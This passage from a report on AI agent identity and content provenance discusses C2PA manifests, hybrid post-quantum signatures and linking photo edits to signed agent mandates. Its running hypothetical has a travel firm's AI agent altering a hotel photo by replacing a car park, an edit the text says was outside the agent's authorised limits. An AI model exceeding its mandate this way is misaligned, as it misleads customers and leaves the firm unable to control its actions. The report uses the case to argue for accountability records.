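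Each manifest must contain exactly one signing credential, so a camera can't sign a manifest with both an old algorithm for old validators and a new one for new validators. C2PA does, however, have a separate list of deprecated algorithms, still empty, that lets it retire an algorithm for new files while validators go on accepting it in old ones.

*Composite ML-DSA for use in Internet PKI* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2024) combines ML-DSA with an older algorithm in a way that fits X.509 certificates. Because the result counts as one algorithm, it should satisfy C2PA's rule about a single credential. A forger would have to break both algorithms, but existing validators would reject the signature until their developers added support for it.

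W3C's verifiable credentials are at a similar stage. According to CADE Project's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials*, the first public draft appeared on 16 June 2026. W3C calls the specification experimental and warns against using it in production. In August, someone sought co-editors on the W3C list for a model that signs a credential with both ML-DSA and the older algorithm Ed25519. If old checking tools could use the Ed25519 signature and ignore the other, companies could switch to ML-DSA at different times.

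A new algorithm can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. For a scheme with 128 bits of strength, that would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and Anthropic's model found the attack in 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The withdrawal did little harm because no one had deployed HAWK, but a camera maker that had already built it into a chip would have had to replace the cameras.

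The attack is a good reason to use two algorithms and to make both replaceable. It does not show that ML-DSA is weak, because ML-DSA and the attacked algorithm rely on different mathematical problems. IETF's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums* adds that attackers may break an algorithm years before the public knows, and that the root certificates at the top of a chain of trust often last about 20 years.

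Old photos are the hardest part. Someone who had broken the old algorithms could forge both a camera's signature and the independent timestamp, making a new fake look like a photo from 2026. The owner of a genuine photo could protect it by adding a new timestamp before the algorithms are broken, and C2PA has allowed timestamps to be added to existing files since version 2.1 (September 2024). But C2PA would first have to permit a quantum-resistant algorithm for timestamps, and then someone would have to update each file.

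Web Bot Auth has fewer problems of this kind, because a signature matters only for minutes and operators can replace a key by editing a page. Its main difficulty is signature size. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 3,228 characters in a web request, compared with 88 for Ed25519. The extra data would add up for an agent that made thousands of requests, though a temporary pass issued after the first check would reduce the total.

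### Can a content record point to the authority behind it?

The travel firm's photo and the customer's purchase leave separate records, and nobody has a standard way to connect them. The pieces already exist, however. In the case of the photo, they could fit together like this:

1. A manager at the travel firm signs a mandate allowing the agent to crop and brighten hotel photos until 31 March. In the design from *Agent Authenticator*, an ordinary passkey is enough to sign it.
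2. The agent asks the image tool to replace the car park, and sends a hash of the mandate with the request.
3. The tool stores the hash in the photo's manifest under a custom name, such as `example.travelfirm.mandate`. C2PA already allows companies to define such names.
4. The travel firm uses CAWG's identity assertion to sign both the hash and the list of edits.
5. In a dispute, the court asks the firm for the mandate and checks that it matches the hash.

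The court would learn who authorised the agent, which company to hold responsible, and that replacing a car park was outside the agent's limits. The tool could have refused the edit if it had checked the mandate, but an image tool's provider has less reason to check than a bank does.

One open decision is where to put the mandate's hash in the C2PA manifest. C2PA lets a later tool remove most assertions from an earlier manifest if it records the removal, but the tool can never remove the list of edits. If the hash were in that list, nobody could remove it without breaking the record, which would be good for evidence but worse for privacy. Someone could also guess a short, predictable mandate by computing hashes of likely texts, so the mandate would need to contain a long random value.

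If the firm loses the mandate, a hash can't prove what the mandate contained. C2PA 2.3 added a way to refer to a web address whose contents may change. Linking to the mandate this way would make it easier to find but would let the firm rewrite it. Using a hash and an address together would solve both problems, as long as somebody kept the file.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same versioned record that an organisation keeps for its human staff. If the manager who authorised the agent had left the firm in February, the record would show that the authority behind a March edit was out of date.

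The link could also run in the other direction. Every C2PA manifest has a unique identifier, so the customer's purchase mandate could include the identifier from the manifest of the photo they saw. This would connect the false garden to the purchase, which no current scheme does, but it would work only if the website had kept the manifest.

A visible, error-corrected code is an alternative for pictures that people screenshot. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that such a code survived screenshots and cropping better than hidden watermarks did. But it might look ugly in the corner of a hotel photo, and a dishonest firm could cut it off.

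No group has made linking content provenance to agent authority its main task. C2PA and CAWG control the content side, while FIDO and the IETF control most of the authority side. C2PA could still add an optional field later, but companies will find it harder to agree on a common format if each has already invented its own field.

### The case for waiting

Settling these questions quickly could create the lock-in the standards are supposed to avoid. An identifier designed for long-lived agents would have worked poorly on platforms that create an agent for each session. A company that had chosen HAWK during its two years of review would now be replacing it. Arthur's warning about picking a winner early also applies.

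Some current proposals are unfinished. Rescorla and Barnes note that one of the protocols they build on may not tie its repeat-visit check to a particular site, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites. Otsuka and colleagues argue that closing the gaps in agent identity will take basic research as well as engineering.

However, waiting leaves victims without evidence and may let companies settle the matter through their products. It is probably best to delay the decisions about format but start keeping the facts now. The booking company could store the session number, the customer's limits and the operator's name in its own format, and software could convert them once a standard existed.

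### Which decisions are most urgent?

This ranking is a judgement about the position in December 2026. In both middle columns, 1 is the most pressing.

| Decision | How soon it closes | How hard it is to undo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues identifiers | 2 | 1 | The IETF has adopted a draft based on web addresses, and websites will build their lists of trusted agents around them |
| What happens to anonymous agents | 1 | 3 | A few network and browser companies can set the default for much of the web, and could change it again |
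| How algorithms get replaced | 4 | 2 | No quantum break is public, but cameras and published files will keep their old signatures |
| What an identifier names | 3 | 4 | Early practice favours the operator, but a session number can be added underneath |
| Who keeps the logs | 5 | 6 | A law or contract can change the rule at any time, though only for logs that still exist |
| Whether content records point to authority | 6 | 5 | Nobody has started a common format, and an optional field can be added for new files |
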